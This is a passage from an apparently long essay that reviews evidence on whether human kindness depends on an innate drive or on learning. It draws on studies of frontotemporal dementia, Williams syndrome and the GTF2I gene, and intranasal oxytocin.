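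The patients were as upset by the scenes as anyone else, so their loss of concern for the person being hurt was separate from their discomfort at seeing it. If they had merely become numb, both concern and discomfort should have fallen.

But the difference rests on two similar questions about feelings, and people with dementia may not have distinguished them as the researchers intended. Baez and colleagues also report that the patients fell short of healthy people only when the harm was deliberate, not when it was accidental. A loss of compassion should presumably affect both, since a crushed toe hurts as much either way. Perhaps the patients lacked some of the extra sympathy that healthy people felt for victims of deliberate harm, which would make the deficit partly one of indignation.

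Lindberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in a study led from the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, looked for empathy using brain scans instead of asking about it. For *Altered Empathy Processing in Frontotemporal Dementia*, they scanned 28 people with bvFTD and 28 healthy people while they looked at photographs of a hand. Half the photographs showed a needle pricking the hand, and half showed a cotton bud touching it. Subtracting the brain's response to the cotton bud from its response to the needle leaves the part related to pain.

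Twelve areas responded more to the needle in healthy people, but only two did in patients. Across the regions that earlier research had linked to sharing feelings, the signal rose by about 21 per cent in healthy people and was almost unchanged in patients (−1 per cent). The groups did not differ in regions linked to working out what others think or feel. Patients with stronger responses to the needle tended to have relatives who rated them as more concerned about others, with a correlation of 0.50. Because there were so few patients, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.78.

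These scans fit poorly with Baez and colleagues' finding that patients were just as upset as other people, because the regions that showed little response are the ones that usually respond when people find it unpleasant to watch someone in pain. The patients may have said they were upset because they knew it was the proper answer. Or the disease may have destroyed so much tissue in these regions that they could no longer produce a normal signal, whatever the patients felt.

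Patients' own reports are a weak guide to their concern for others. In Lindberg and colleagues' study, patients rated their own concern slightly higher than healthy people rated theirs. Relatives' reports are imperfect too. Relatives rated the same patients' concern at 3.14 on average, about what healthy people gave themselves (3.11), which is hard to reconcile with a disease that doctors diagnose partly by loss of empathy.

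Hua and colleagues found that some emotions become stronger. They attached electrodes to the faces of 26 patients and 25 healthy people to detect tiny movements in the muscles used for smiling and frowning, then showed them ten photographs of a man with different expressions. The patients' smiling muscles reacted more than healthy people's to the happy and proud faces, but also to the neutral, surprised and disgusted ones. Their frowning muscles reacted normally. Before the task began, the patients had also reported feeling more amusement, love and other positive emotions than healthy people did.

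People whose smiling muscles reacted most had the least concern for others, according to those who knew them. Hua and colleagues suggest that a good mood that nothing disturbs makes patients less likely to notice or share someone else's distress. The correlation was very strong (−0.94), but only 16 people had these ratings, and only seven of them were patients. The averages for the happy and proud faces also seem to depend on a few patients with very large reactions. The good mood may not cause the indifference, since the same damage could produce both.

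The study makes it unlikely that these patients have lost the capacity for pleasure. They enjoy themselves, and many seek out sweets and alcohol more eagerly than before. If the disease has removed a source of reward, it must be a fairly specific one.

### A drive, a motive or a piece of knowledge?

On the drive account, the simplest explanation is that bvFTD destroys the drive for compassion. Patients still recognise suffering, at least sometimes, and may even find it unpleasant, but another person's relief no longer rewards them. Of the available results, those of Baez and colleagues fit this explanation best. Concern fell early and in isolation, regardless of how well the patients could think.

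In 2011, a team led by the neuroscientist Jorge Moll linked the loss of prosocial sentiments, such as guilt and pity, in frontotemporal dementia to damage in the frontal pole and the septal area. The frontal pole is at the very front of the brain. The septal area is a small region near the midline with close connections to the hypothalamus, and it is a plausible place to look for an innate social drive. Researchers have since tried oxytocin as a treatment for the disease.

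Other studies of dementia have linked loss of empathy to different regions. *The Role of the Right Hemisphere in Emotional and Behavioral Disorders* (Gainotti, 2019) describes a study of 123 patients in which those with less empathy had less tissue at the tip of the right temporal lobe, in a nearby region involved in recognising faces, in the right striatum, and in the subcallosal gyrus, which lies in or next to the sgACC. Only the subcallosal gyrus is close to the septal area, and it is also close to the cortex that Gueguen and colleagues linked to learning what rewards a stranger. A drive and a system that learns from it could be next to each other, and loss of brain tissue will often affect both.

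Perhaps the patients have stopped caring about nearly everything, and other people are simply where their families notice it most. Rouse, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural changes in frontotemporal dementia and their cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates*, asked carers about 26 people with bvFTD, 21 people with semantic dementia and 18 healthy people. Semantic dementia is a related disease that begins at the front of the temporal lobes and gradually takes away the meanings of words, objects and faces. One questionnaire measured three kinds of apathy on a scale from 0 to 4, with higher scores for more apathy:

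| Kind of apathy | bvFTD | Semantic dementia | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not starting or finishing things | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Not seeking company | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Not reacting emotionally | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

People with bvFTD scored high on all three kinds of apathy. They differed most from healthy people in starting and finishing things, which needn't involve anyone else. A statistical analysis of all the questionnaires also grouped the three kinds of apathy with neglect of washing, dressing and everyday chores. People who had stopped reacting to others had usually stopped doing much for themselves too. The learning account predicts this pattern if the disease wears away learned values in general.

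The patients themselves seemed unaware of this. They rated their own apathy about the same as healthy people rated theirs, and their ratings did not reliably correlate with their carers' ratings of them.

Apathy can't be the full explanation, though. An apathetic person might fail to visit a sick friend, but apathy doesn't explain why he would steal from her. In the Giving Game, both cards took the same effort, and the patients reliably chose the one that paid them more when they had something to gain. So they gave less even though they were motivated enough to choose.

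### Losing the idea of kindness

Someone might also behave badly because he no longer knows what tactless or generous behaviour is. *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* (Rouse, Binney and colleagues, 2024) proposes that social behaviour depends on the front parts of the temporal lobes, which store knowledge about people, emotions and norms, and on the prefrontal cortex, which selects the relevant knowledge and applies it. On this model, people with semantic dementia behave badly mainly because they have lost the knowledge, and people with bvFTD mainly because they can't use it.

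The 2025 study tested this directly. Besides using the carers' questionnaires, it measured whether patients could identify famous people, understand abstract social words, recognise emotions, judge what social norms allow and detect sarcasm. If losing this knowledge causes bad behaviour, patients with the least of it should have the worst behaviour.

People with semantic dementia knew less about social behaviour but behaved better than people with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD). Of the 45 specific problems covered by the questionnaires, 25 were more common in bvFTD and none was more common in semantic dementia. Across all the patients, bad behaviour was not associated with poor social knowledge or with shrinkage at the front of the temporal lobes. Apathy was associated with poor performance on tests of planning and flexible thinking, particularly one in which the rule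 keeps changing.

The evidence from the scans was weaker. Rouse and colleagues at first found no brain region related to apathy. After they relaxed their statistical threshold and adjusted for each patient's total tissue loss, apathy was associated with shrinkage in the anterior cingulate cortex and two areas further back.

The two diseases differ most clearly in emotional reactions. On that scale, people with bvFTD scored nearly three times as high as healthy people. People with semantic dementia did not differ reliably from healthy people, even though they had lost far more social knowledge than people with bvFTD. It seems that someone can forget much of what they knew about people and still respond to them emotionally.

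Rouse and colleagues defend their model by suggesting that the questionnaires mostly detect failures of control and miss misbehaviour that comes from not understanding. They also point out that they did not measure loss of empathy directly. Both points are fair, and the second matters a great deal here because the emotional apathy scale is only a rough substitute for such a measure.

The choice of patients may also have affected the results. In 18 of the 21 people with semantic dementia, the left side of the brain had shrunk more than the right, and most research links emotional and social problems to damage on the right. Gainotti describes a study in which 11 of 12 patients with mainly right-sided frontotemporal disease showed socially undesirable behaviour early on, compared with two of 19 whose disease was mainly on the left. Semantic dementia that mainly affects the right side might therefore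 reduce concern for others much more than Rouse and colleagues' results suggest.

Rouse and colleagues reply that patients with right-sided disease tend to have lost more brain tissue overall, including in the frontal lobes. Studying surgical patients avoids this problem. In *Social-semantic knowledge in frontotemporal dementia and after anterior temporal lobe resection*, Rouse, Halai and colleagues (2024) included people who had had the front of one temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy. Removal on the right did not selectively impair social knowledge, and such operations do not generally change behaviour. But the remaining temporal lobe may be enough on its own, and dementia eventually damages both.

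### "I know it's wrong"

Many people with bvFTD can still say how they ought to behave. In Baez and colleagues' study, patients answered 22 questions about whether something would be acceptable in front of an acquaintance and made about as many mistakes as healthy people. Capitani and colleagues describe a comparison of 26 people with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people, in which all three groups still knew moral norms. Those with frontotemporal dementia had trouble only with quick judgements that depend on emotion.

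People with frontotemporal dementia can make worse moral judgements than Koenigs and colleagues' patients with vmPFC damage, who answered the easy cases normally. In *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, patients chose the coldly practical answer more often than healthy people even in the easy cases. The patients who were worst at processing emotion in faces were the most likely to do this, and patients' answers were related to the volume of their vmPFC. So patients may not always apply a rule they know, even when they only have to give an answer.

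Knowing a rule is also different from knowing what will happen if one breaks it. In *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour*, Zahn, Green and colleagues (2017) tested 19 patients with features of bvFTD or semantic dementia. Five had trouble describing the long-term consequences of social behaviour but could still describe the immediate ones. Six had trouble with the meaning of social concepts but not with long-term consequences, and one showed the reverse. A patient could therefore know that stealing is wrong and that the shopkeeper will be angry, but not foresee that he might lose his job. Such a failure of foresight could make a kind person behave badly.

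People with frontotemporal dementia can know that their behaviour is inappropriate and still continue it. Liljegren and colleagues found criminal behaviour in the police and medical records of 42 per cent of 119 people with frontotemporal dementia, compared with 15 per cent of 101 people with Alzheimer's disease. The offences included traffic violations (19 per cent against 2 per cent), theft (13 against 2) and sexual advances (9 against 2). Among those who offended, 82 per cent of the people with frontotemporal dementia did so more than once, compared with 53 per cent of those with Alzheimer's disease. When asked, several patients could say that what they were doing was inappropriate, but they carried on and made excuses.

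These records come from doctors, nurses and families, and most of the incidents never reached the police. The researchers also knew each patient's diagnosis when they read the notes, which may have widened the gap. But 15 per cent of the people with frontotemporal dementia came into contact with the police because of a crime, compared with 2 per cent of those with Alzheimer's disease, a difference that bias in reading the notes seems unlikely to explain.

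Other studies found the same order among the diseases. *Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) combined 14 of them and found average rates of criminal behaviour of 53 per cent in bvFTD, 35 per cent in semantic dementia and 12 per cent in Alzheimer's disease. The definition was broad enough to include urinating in public, and most of the offences were minor. The high rate in semantic dementia fits the social-knowledge explanation better than Rouse and colleagues' questionnaire results did, although the disease also spreads to the frontal lobes, and that damage could also contribute.

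Crime doesn't necessarily rise as the disease gets worse. Schroeter and colleagues describe research that matched Finnish medical records with police records for about 90,000 people with dementia. People with frontotemporal dementia committed more crimes than the general population in the four years before diagnosis, but not after it. This is probably because relatives took away their car keys and bank cards, or because they became too apathetic or disabled to commit crimes, rather than because they began to care again.

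Crime is a crude measure of concern for others. Someone may run a red light because he is impulsive, or leave a shop without paying because he is confused. But if confusion alone explained the crimes, patients with Alzheimer's disease, who forget far more, should have committed them at least as often as patients with frontotemporal dementia.

### Too much damage to choose between the accounts

Frontotemporal dementia is evidence that people can stop caring about others even after doing so for most of their lives. These patients became inconsiderate despite a lifetime of good habits, and often while they still knew right from wrong. Their concern for others had always depended on something in the brain that the disease could damage.

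bvFTD might damage an innate drive that kept rewarding kindness, or the cortex that stored what was learned. If either failed overnight, timing could distinguish them. A learned value should fade over a number of occasions without its reward, but disappear at once if the store were lost. But a person may have twenty chances to comfort a friend in a few months, and bvFTD develops over years, so families would see much the same gradual change in either case.

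The drive account predicts that concern will disappear early, even while other values last. Concern does disappear early, and the patients in the Giving Game still wanted money. But Rouse and colleagues' patients had lost interest in so much else that the learning account fits the evidence about as well. The mixed account predicts that mature concern will disappear before simple pleasure in other people does. Hua and colleagues' patients are weak evidence for this. They had little concern for anybody and smiled at a happy face, but they also smiled at a disgusted face, so their smiles may not have shown pleasure in other people.

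Liljegren and colleagues' autopsies hint at which brain damage matters. Different abnormal proteins build up in the brain in different forms of frontotemporal dementia. Among patients with deposits of a protein called tau, 14 per cent had shown criminal behaviour, compared with 59 per cent of those without. Many of the tau patients had diseases concentrated in structures near the midline, including the brainstem, while the damage in patients without tau deposits was mainly in the cortex. If innate drives in the brainstem were all that kept people decent, the tau patients should have had the higher rate of criminal behaviour.

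This is slight evidence that losing cortex does more harm. But the midline diseases also make it hard to move, which gives patients fewer opportunities to steal. The researchers also didn't measure the damage to each patient's hypothalamus, the other place where Byrnes expects to find the drives.

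## Is Williams syndrome a stronger drive to be kind?

Unlike frontotemporal dementia, which takes away concern that a person may have spent decades learning, Williams syndrome affects people before they have learned anything. They lack one of the usual two copies of a group of neighbouring genes on chromosome 7. About one baby in 7,500 has the syndrome, and many of these children grow up to treat any stranger as a friend. If losing the genes also makes people more willing to make sacrifices to help others, that would be good evidence that genes can strengthen or weaken a drive to be kind.

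Williams syndrome affects much more than friendliness. Järvinen and Bellugi (2013), in *What does Williams syndrome reveal about the determinants of social behavior?*, report an average IQ of 50 to 60, with better language than spatial skills. They say that people with the syndrome are keen to start conversations but can't keep them going, and have trouble making friends. They are rarely shy, but many are very anxious about things other than people. Kleberg, Willfors and colleagues (2023), in *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome*, found that 15 of the 22 participants they interviewed had a current anxiety disorder.

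People with Williams syndrome also find it hard to work out what others are thinking. *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* (Foti, Costanzo and colleagues, 2024) reports that people with the syndrome can match photographs of faces that show the same emotion, but that most studies find they struggle with false-belief tasks. In a typical task, a boy leaves the room, someone moves his toy, and the participant has to say where the boy will look for it. People who walk up to everyone and can't tell when someone means to deceive them are easy to exploit. A 2026 review, *Autistic Traits, Pragmatic Difficulties, and Adaptive Outcomes in Williams Syndrome*, reports that some people with the syndrome have social difficulties that overlap with those of autism, although the causes may be different.

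### Friendly or kind?

Suppose a man who loves company sees a woman crying at a bus stop and goes over to her. He may want her to feel better, or he may just like meeting people, in which case he would have gone over as quickly if she had been laughing. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what he does when helping means giving something up or brings him no company.

There is strong evidence that people with Williams syndrome want social contact. Haas and Smith (2015), in *Oxytocin, vasopressin, and Williams syndrome*, cite studies in which people with the syndrome were more willing than others to approach strangers, even before school age. They also look at faces for longer and are slower to look away.

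Some evidence also suggests unusual sympathy. Parents rate their children with the syndrome as highly empathic. In a 2016 experiment that Foti and colleagues describe, an experimenter pretended to hurt her knee, and young children with Williams syndrome comforted her more than typical children or children with Down syndrome did. But when she spilled some beads, children in all the groups helped pick them up, and when she asked for help folding a toy tunnel, those with Williams syndrome helped less than typical children. Folding the tunnel probably required spatial skills that they lacked. The bead result is harder to square with the idea that they are especially kind, because picking up beads is easy. Comforting someone also involves much more contact than tidying up does.

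Hardly anyone has tested whether people with Williams syndrome will help others when it means giving something up. Foti and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment on sharing or fairness in people with the syndrome. They gave six sweets each to 17 people with the syndrome, whose average age was 22 and average mental age about six, and to 20 typical children aged about six. Participants could put sweets in a red box to keep or in a blue box for another child, whom the experimenter said she would see later. The experimenter turned away while they decided. Each person did this once without an example, then twice more after watching an adult, who gave away five of her six sweets one time and one sweet the other time.

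Without an example to follow, people with Williams syndrome gave about as much as the six-year-olds, in the plainest test so far of whether people with the syndrome are more generous. After watching the adult, those with the syndrome gave more than before, whether she had been generous or selfish, while the six-year-olds gave less. After seeing the generous adult, the number who gave away more than half their sweets rose from two to five among the 17 people with the syndrome, and from none to two among the 20 children.

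These changes are less certain than they look. Foti and colleagues tested them with a method that ranks each person's three trials. With 17 people, its result can't exceed 34, but they report 77.64, so the analysis probably contains an error. Everyone also started with the trial that had no example, so some of the change may have come from repeating the task. Direct comparisons between the groups are safer, but they show a reliable difference only after the selfish example, and even that difference is barely reliable.

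Foti and colleagues conclude that social motivation is enough to produce generous sharing. But autistic people, who tend to be less drawn to others, also give about as much as comparable people do when nobody sets an example, so liking people doesn't seem to have much effect on how many sweets someone gives. Perhaps the participants with Williams syndrome learned from watching an adult give anything at all that giving was the nice thing to do, and they wanted to be nice.

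Fourteen of them also played a game with a puppet, as did 17 typical children. The experimenter set out one sweet for the participant and four for the puppet, and the participant could accept or refuse. If the participant refused, neither got anything. Both groups refused this offer more often than an offer of one sweet each, although Foti and colleagues had expected the people with Williams syndrome to accept it. Giving up your own sweet to stop somebody else from getting four is close to the opposite of kindness. When the participant was to get four and the puppet one, neither group gave up the four to make things fair. However, a puppet can't eat sweets, and some participants may not have thought there was anybody to be kind to.

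### Is a smile worth more?

The most obvious explanation of the friendliness is that people with Williams syndrome find other people more rewarding. Kleberg and colleagues tested this by seeing whether a smile would help them learn something unrelated to people. Their participants were 25 people with the syndrome, 24 people with other rare genetic conditions that cause intellectual disability, and 56 typical people. Each chose 75 times between two balloons and had to learn which was better. One balloon won two-thirds of the time and the other one-third. A win produced a smiling woman on the screen in one round and a pile of gold coins in another. Losses looked the same in both rounds.

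| Group | Chose the better balloon for smiles | Chose the better balloon for coins |
|---|---|---|
| Williams syndrome | 63% | 59% |
| Other intellectual disabilities | 62% | 61% |
| Typical | 66% | 68% |

Only the people with Williams syndrome did reliably better with smiles. They also chose more consistently. Kleberg and colleagues then fitted a learning model to find out why. It uses the standard rule for learning from reward, but lets each person give different weights to winning and losing:

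value of a win = 1 − d

value of a loss = −d

If d is 0.5, wins and losses affect a person equally. People with Williams syndrome had a d well above 0.5 in both rounds, so losses affected them more than wins did. Smiles lowered their d but did not reliably change their learning rate.

As an invented example of why this helps, suppose a balloon starts with a value of 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. If d is 0.8, a win raises the balloon's value to 0.1 and a loss then lowers it to −0.35. If d is 0.6, the value rises to 0.2 and then falls to −0.2. Even the better balloon loses a third of the time, so someone who reacts strongly to every loss keeps abandoning it. People with Williams syndrome switched after 89 per cent of losses in the coin round and 82 per cent in the smile round, compared with a little over half for typical people.

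Within the Williams group, participants with a lower d in the smile round chose better, with a correlation of −0.88. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kleberg and colleagues estimated d from the same choices.

The results may reflect indifference to coins as much as love of smiles. With smiles, people with Williams syndrome did about as well as those with other intellectual disabilities, and with coins they did slightly worse. Either way, they valued smiles more than coins, and smiles improved their choices between balloons. Turner and Pope's account requires this kind of process, in which a simple social reward trains a general learning system. Kleberg and colleagues also cite a study of preschoolers with the syndrome, who copied a friendly adult more than a neutral one. But the participants in the balloon task were 24 years old on average, so they may have learned to value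 smiles.

### Less afraid, or less able to hold back?

Most people feel some wariness about strangers, and people with Williams syndrome may lack it. Haas and Smith cite brain scans in which the amygdalas of people with Williams syndrome responded less than other people's to fearful faces and more to happy ones. *Preserved search asymmetry in the detection of fearful faces among neutral faces* (Hirai, Muramatsu and colleagues, 2017) describes a study that also used pictures of frightening scenes. The amygdalas of people with Williams syndrome responded more to the scenes than to the faces, the reverse of the typical pattern. This explanation fits better than the others because people with Williams syndrome are afraid of many things but not of strangers.

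The orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes and overlaps with the vmPFC, helps to regulate the amygdala. Crespi and Hurd (2014), in *Cognitive-behavioral phenotypes of Williams syndrome are associated with genetic variation*, cite scans suggesting that this regulation is abnormal in Williams syndrome.

People with Williams syndrome don't seem to miss signs of fear in others. Hirai and colleagues asked 13 of them to find a fearful face among neutral ones, and a neutral face among fearful ones. Like typical children and adults, they found the fearful face faster. This doesn't rule out a problem in the amygdala, since a patient whose amygdala was destroyed on both sides could also detect fearful faces. People with the syndrome may notice that a face is frightened without feeling alarmed themselves.

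Findings on physical arousal in people with Williams syndrome are mixed. Järvinen and Bellugi review studies in which their skin conductance, a measure of arousal based on sweating, was generally low but rose normally in response to a live face. Looking at pictures of faces slowed their hearts in one study and sped them up in another. Most people's skin response faded as they saw more faces, but that of people with Williams syndrome did not, perhaps because every face stays as interesting to them as the first.

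Another possibility is that people with Williams syndrome are no keener on strangers than other sociable people, but can't stop themselves from approaching them. Hirai and colleagues cite evidence that people with the syndrome have problems with planning and self-control like those in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. When they had to hold back from pressing a button, parts of their frontal lobes were less active than in other people. Weak self-control probably plays a part, but it can't explain why they want to approach strangers in the first place, since many impulsive people ignore strangers. The participants in the puppet game also turned down a sweet right in front of them, which takes some self-control.

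Misreading faces is the weakest of the explanations. People with the syndrome do judge unfamiliar faces to be unusually approachable, even faces that show negative emotions. But they recognise emotions fairly well in simple tests, so they can probably often see that a stranger is angry and still want to talk to him.

### The trail to GTF2I

A few people are missing only part of the stretch of chromosome 7 that is usually deleted in Williams syndrome. Geneticists can work out which genes matter by comparing what these people have lost with how they behave. The main candidate for social behaviour is GTF2I, which makes a protein that regulates many other genes. *Role of Splice Variants of Gtf2i*, a 2017 review, describes patients with shorter deletions and normal IQs, whose cases connect GTF2I with unusual social behaviour but not with poor spatial skills. *Modeling Williams syndrome from a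 neurodevelopmental perspective*, a 2026 review, describes patients who still had both copies of GTF2I and its neighbour GTF2IRD1, and whose spatial skills were better than is usual in the syndrome. GTF2IRD1 might account for this, but it is hard to be sure what any one gene does because there are so few patients and they tend to lose or keep several genes together.

Crespi and Hurd compared 488 healthy students with different versions of the gene GTF2I on a score that combined low social anxiety with poor communication, a combination they took to be typical of Williams syndrome. The score could range from about 0.1 to 1.4. Students with two copies of the rarer version averaged about 0.60, while the others averaged a little over 0.70. Neither anxiety nor communication differed reliably by itself in the main analysis. Common gene variants usually have tiny effects on personality, which a sample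 of this size would rarely detect, so the result could easily be a fluke. Crespi and Hurd also didn't measure kindness or friendliness.

Some people have an extra copy of the same region instead of a missing one. *Transcription Factor 2I Regulates Neuronal Development via TRPC3 in 7q11.23 Disorder Models* lists speech delay, social anxiety and autism among the effects. The evidence only partly fits the idea that fewer copies of the region mean more sociability, because autistic traits are common in Williams syndrome as well. The results in mice are also mixed. Martin, Iceberg and Allaf (2017), in *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i*, found that mice with one copy of the Gtf2i gene were unusually sociable, but mice with three copies were no less sociable than normal.

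Other mouse studies support a role for GTF2I in particular. *Extensive characterization of a Williams syndrome murine model* (2023) reports that when researchers restored the activity of the neighbouring gene in mice with a Williams-type deletion, the mice got better at some movement tasks but stayed just as sociable. *Gtf2i-encoded transcription factor Tfii-i regulates myelination via Sox10 and Mbp regulatory elements* (2025) describes mice without GTF2I in the excitatory neurons of the forebrain, most of which are in the cortex and hippocampus. These mice were more sociable and had defective myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres.

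*Unaltered empathy-related behaviors in Williams–Beuren syndrome mouse models* (So, Cha and colleagues, March 2026) is the most relevant mouse study for kindness. The researchers tested mice that lacked one copy of either half of the Williams region. They first had each mouse watch another receive electric shocks, to see whether the observer would freeze, as rats can. They then measured how long mice spent grooming and touching a partner that had just been shocked, which they regard as a form of comforting. Mice with either deletion froze, groomed and touched about as much as normal mice.

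One of the two halves includes GTF2I, and mice without it were unusually sociable in earlier research. So the same deletion that makes mice seek company doesn't seem to make them comfort each other more. The researchers suggest that people with Williams syndrome may seem more empathic only because they are less inhibited around others. But each group had only about ten mice, too few to detect a modest difference, and none of the mice lacked the whole region, whereas most patients do.

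These genes also affect much more than social behaviour, so a gene that changes sociability needn't be specifically for sociability. In *Multiscale modeling uncovers 7q11.23 copy number variation–dependent changes in ribosomal biogenesis* (2024), researchers grew neurons and brain organoids, which are small clumps of developing brain tissue, from human stem cells. Cells with the deletion turned into neurons later than normal, and cells with the duplication did so earlier. GTF2I accounts for only about 10 to 20 per cent of the abnormal gene activity in such cells. Another organoid study, *A human forebrain organoid model reveals the essential function of GTF2IRD1-TTR-ERK axis* (2024), links the neighbouring gene GTF2IRD1 to problems in early brain development. The mice in *A Del(5Ncf1-Fkbp6) mouse model of Williams syndrome* (2025), which lack most of the region, are very sociable but also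 have abnormal blood vessels in the heart and brain.

### Too much oxytocin?

The missing genes might make people friendly by raising their levels of oxytocin. For *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Are Dysregulated in Williams Syndrome* (2012), Dai, Carter and colleagues took resting blood samples from 13 people with the syndrome and eight without it. The median oxytocin level was about three times as high in the people with Williams syndrome (538 picograms per millilitre, compared with 181). Vasopressin, a closely related hormone, was also somewhat higher (78 compared with 61), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

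Participants then listened to their favourite music and later put one hand in cold water. After the cold water, oxytocin rose by 26 per cent in people with Williams syndrome and 4 per cent in the others. After the music, the percentage increases did not differ reliably between the groups. Because oxytocin rose after cold water, it may be responding to excitement of any kind. Dai and colleagues did not test how it changes when another person comes in.

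Among the 11 people with Williams syndrome who had scores for social behaviour, those with more oxytocin were more willing to approach strangers but had worse everyday social skills. If oxytocin contributes to the syndrome, it seems to contribute to the urge to approach people rather than the ability to get on with them.

Even the finding that people with Williams syndrome have higher oxytocin levels is uncertain. The groups were small, and Martins, Gabay and colleagues (2020), in *Salivary and plasmatic oxytocin are not reliable trait markers*, question whether a single blood measurement can show how much oxytocin someone normally has. Dai and colleagues found higher levels in people with Williams syndrome at all ten of their measurements, but they took them all in one afternoon. Blood levels may also differ from levels in the brain.

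It is also unclear how the deletion would raise oxytocin. Haas and Smith point out that nobody has shown that any of the missing genes acts on it directly. They found that the gene for the oxytocin receptor was more active in samples from eight children with the syndrome than in those from nine other children, but a later study found it was less active.

Nygaard, Swift and colleagues (2021), in *Oxytocin receptor activation does not mediate associative fear deficits*, studied mice that lacked one copy of the whole region. These mice had almost exactly the same blood oxytocin levels as normal mice. Back in a box where they had received shocks, they froze less than normal mice, as if they had learned less fear. Extra oxytocin can reduce freezing, so the researchers tested whether blocking the oxytocin receptors in the brain would bring the fear back, and found that it didn't.

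This makes it unlikely that excess oxytocin was weakening the mice's memory of fear, although only seven mice with the deletion received the drug. It doesn't show whether oxytocin affects how sociable the mice are. The mice also differ from people with the syndrome, who tend to have more nonsocial fears of this kind.

### What could the missing genes be changing?

Many studies of genes and behaviour struggle to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing, because friendly parents pass on their genes and also raise their children in a friendly home. Williams syndrome avoids this problem. The deletion usually arises by chance in families with no history of it, so the parents' own friendliness can't explain the child's. The deletion must therefore cause the difference, directly or indirectly, even if the child's experience then adds to it.

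That something could still be fairly general, as the learning account predicts. It can't just be a lack of fear, because people with the syndrome have many other fears. But a child who talks well and can't do jigsaws might soon find people more entertaining than anything else, and adults tend to reward a smiling child with attention. Intellectual disability alone doesn't seem to have this effect on learning, since smiles didn't help Kleberg and colleagues' comparison group. But they excluded conditions that make people unusually sociable, so their study can't show how often intellectual disability leads to sociability.

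The mice without GTF2I in their forebrain neurons became more sociable, which a simple version of the drive account doesn't easily explain. They lost the gene mainly in the cortex and hippocampus, rather than in the hypothalamus or brainstem, where Byrnes places the innate drives. He could reply that the cortex affects which people and situations trigger a drive. The drive itself might then be normal in Williams syndrome, and strangers might trigger it more easily.

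Byrnes's circuit could produce the syndrome if its setting for strangers moved from neutral towards "friend". People with Williams syndrome would then feel compassion for nearly everyone, and they should give more to a stranger even without first seeing somebody else give. They didn't, although they did comfort the woman with the hurt knee. The mixed account, in which helping depends on later learning, fits slightly better, because participants in the sweets experiment may have become more generous after seeing somebody else give.

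Tasks that use sweets and puppets are a poor way to choose between the accounts. The handle-squeezing task would be a better test, because someone who only wanted company would have little reason to work for a person they saw only as a gloved hand on the other side of a door.

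## Does oxytocin make people care about others?

In Williams syndrome, it is hard to separate the effects of the missing genes from those of learning. Oxytocin is easier to study because researchers can test volunteers within an hour of a dose. If the dose made people kinder, that would support the idea of an innate drive, because an hour is too short for people to learn to care about strangers.

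Neurons in two parts of the hypothalamus make oxytocin. According to *Pharmacologic Approaches for the Management of Apathy in Neurodegenerative Disorders*, it has only one known receptor, the protein that lets a cell respond to it. Leng, Leng and Ludwig (2022) explain in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* that the larger oxytocin neurons all reach the pituitary gland, which releases oxytocin into the blood. This oxytocin helps the uterus contract during labour and makes milk flow during nursing. Some of the same neurons also branch to the amygdala and other parts of the forebrain.

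A female rat normally starts gathering pups, cleaning them and letting them suckle only after she has given birth, and she doesn't have to learn how. In 1979, Pedersen and Prange reported that virgin rats did the same after oxytocin was injected into their brains, as long as they had first received the hormone oestrogen. Similar injections made ewes accept a lamb. Prairie voles, small rodents that live in lasting pairs, normally bond after mating. Females given oxytocin in the brain bonded without mating, and a drug that blocks the oxytocin receptor stopped mated females from bonding.

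Oxytocin looked like the best candidate for the chemical behind an innate drive to care for others, if such a drive exists. It comes from the hypothalamus, where Byrnes expects to find such drives, and it seemed to make animals care for others without any learning. But Leng and colleagues note that the 1979 dose was more than a rat's whole brain contains, and that some laboratories couldn't reproduce the result. Mice bred without oxytocin can't feed their pups but otherwise seem to look after them normally. Caring for one's own young or mate is also different from caring about others in general. Bonded prairie voles attack strangers, and injected oxytocin made dominant male squirrel monkeys more aggressive.

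### The trust game

Most of the excitement about oxytocin in humans goes back to one experiment. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues (2005) had male students in Zurich spray oxytocin or a placebo up their noses and play a trust game 50 minutes later. Each investor had 12 units of money and could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them to an anonymous trustee, who also started with 12. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent. If the investor sent all 12, the trustee had 48 and could either return 24, leaving them equal, or keep everything.

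Other students played a version with no trustee. A random mechanism decided how much they got back, with the same odds as in the real game.

| | Oxytocin | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent to a trustee | 9.6 | 8.1 |
| Investors who always sent a trustee everything | 45% | 21% |
| Average amount sent when chance decided the return | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Kosfeld and colleagues concluded that oxytocin makes people more willing to take risks specifically with other people. However, each group in the trust game had only 29 investors, and the difference between the groups was significant only on a one-tailed test, which checked for an increase but not a decrease.

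Leng and colleagues also repeat a criticism from the statistics literature. An effect in one game and none in the other doesn't show that the two games differ, because the missing effect could be bad luck. The right test compares the two effects directly. From the averages and spreads in the 2005 paper, it comes out roughly as:

(1.5 − 0) ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.3

Oxytocin added 1.5 units in the trust game and nothing in the game of chance. The standard error of the difference between those effects is about 1.2, so the difference is about 1.25 standard errors, and it would need to be about 2 to count as significant. The experiment therefore can't rule out that oxytocin affects risk-taking in general.

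Even if the result were solid, it would be weak evidence that oxytocin makes people kinder. Someone may send money to a stranger because he hopes to get more back. Trustees' behavior is a better test, since they only lose money by returning it, and those who had taken oxytocin returned no more than the others. Kosfeld and colleagues wrote that oxytocin did not increase a general inclination to behave prosocially, but that conclusion has had much less attention than the paper's title.

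### Twenty years of replications

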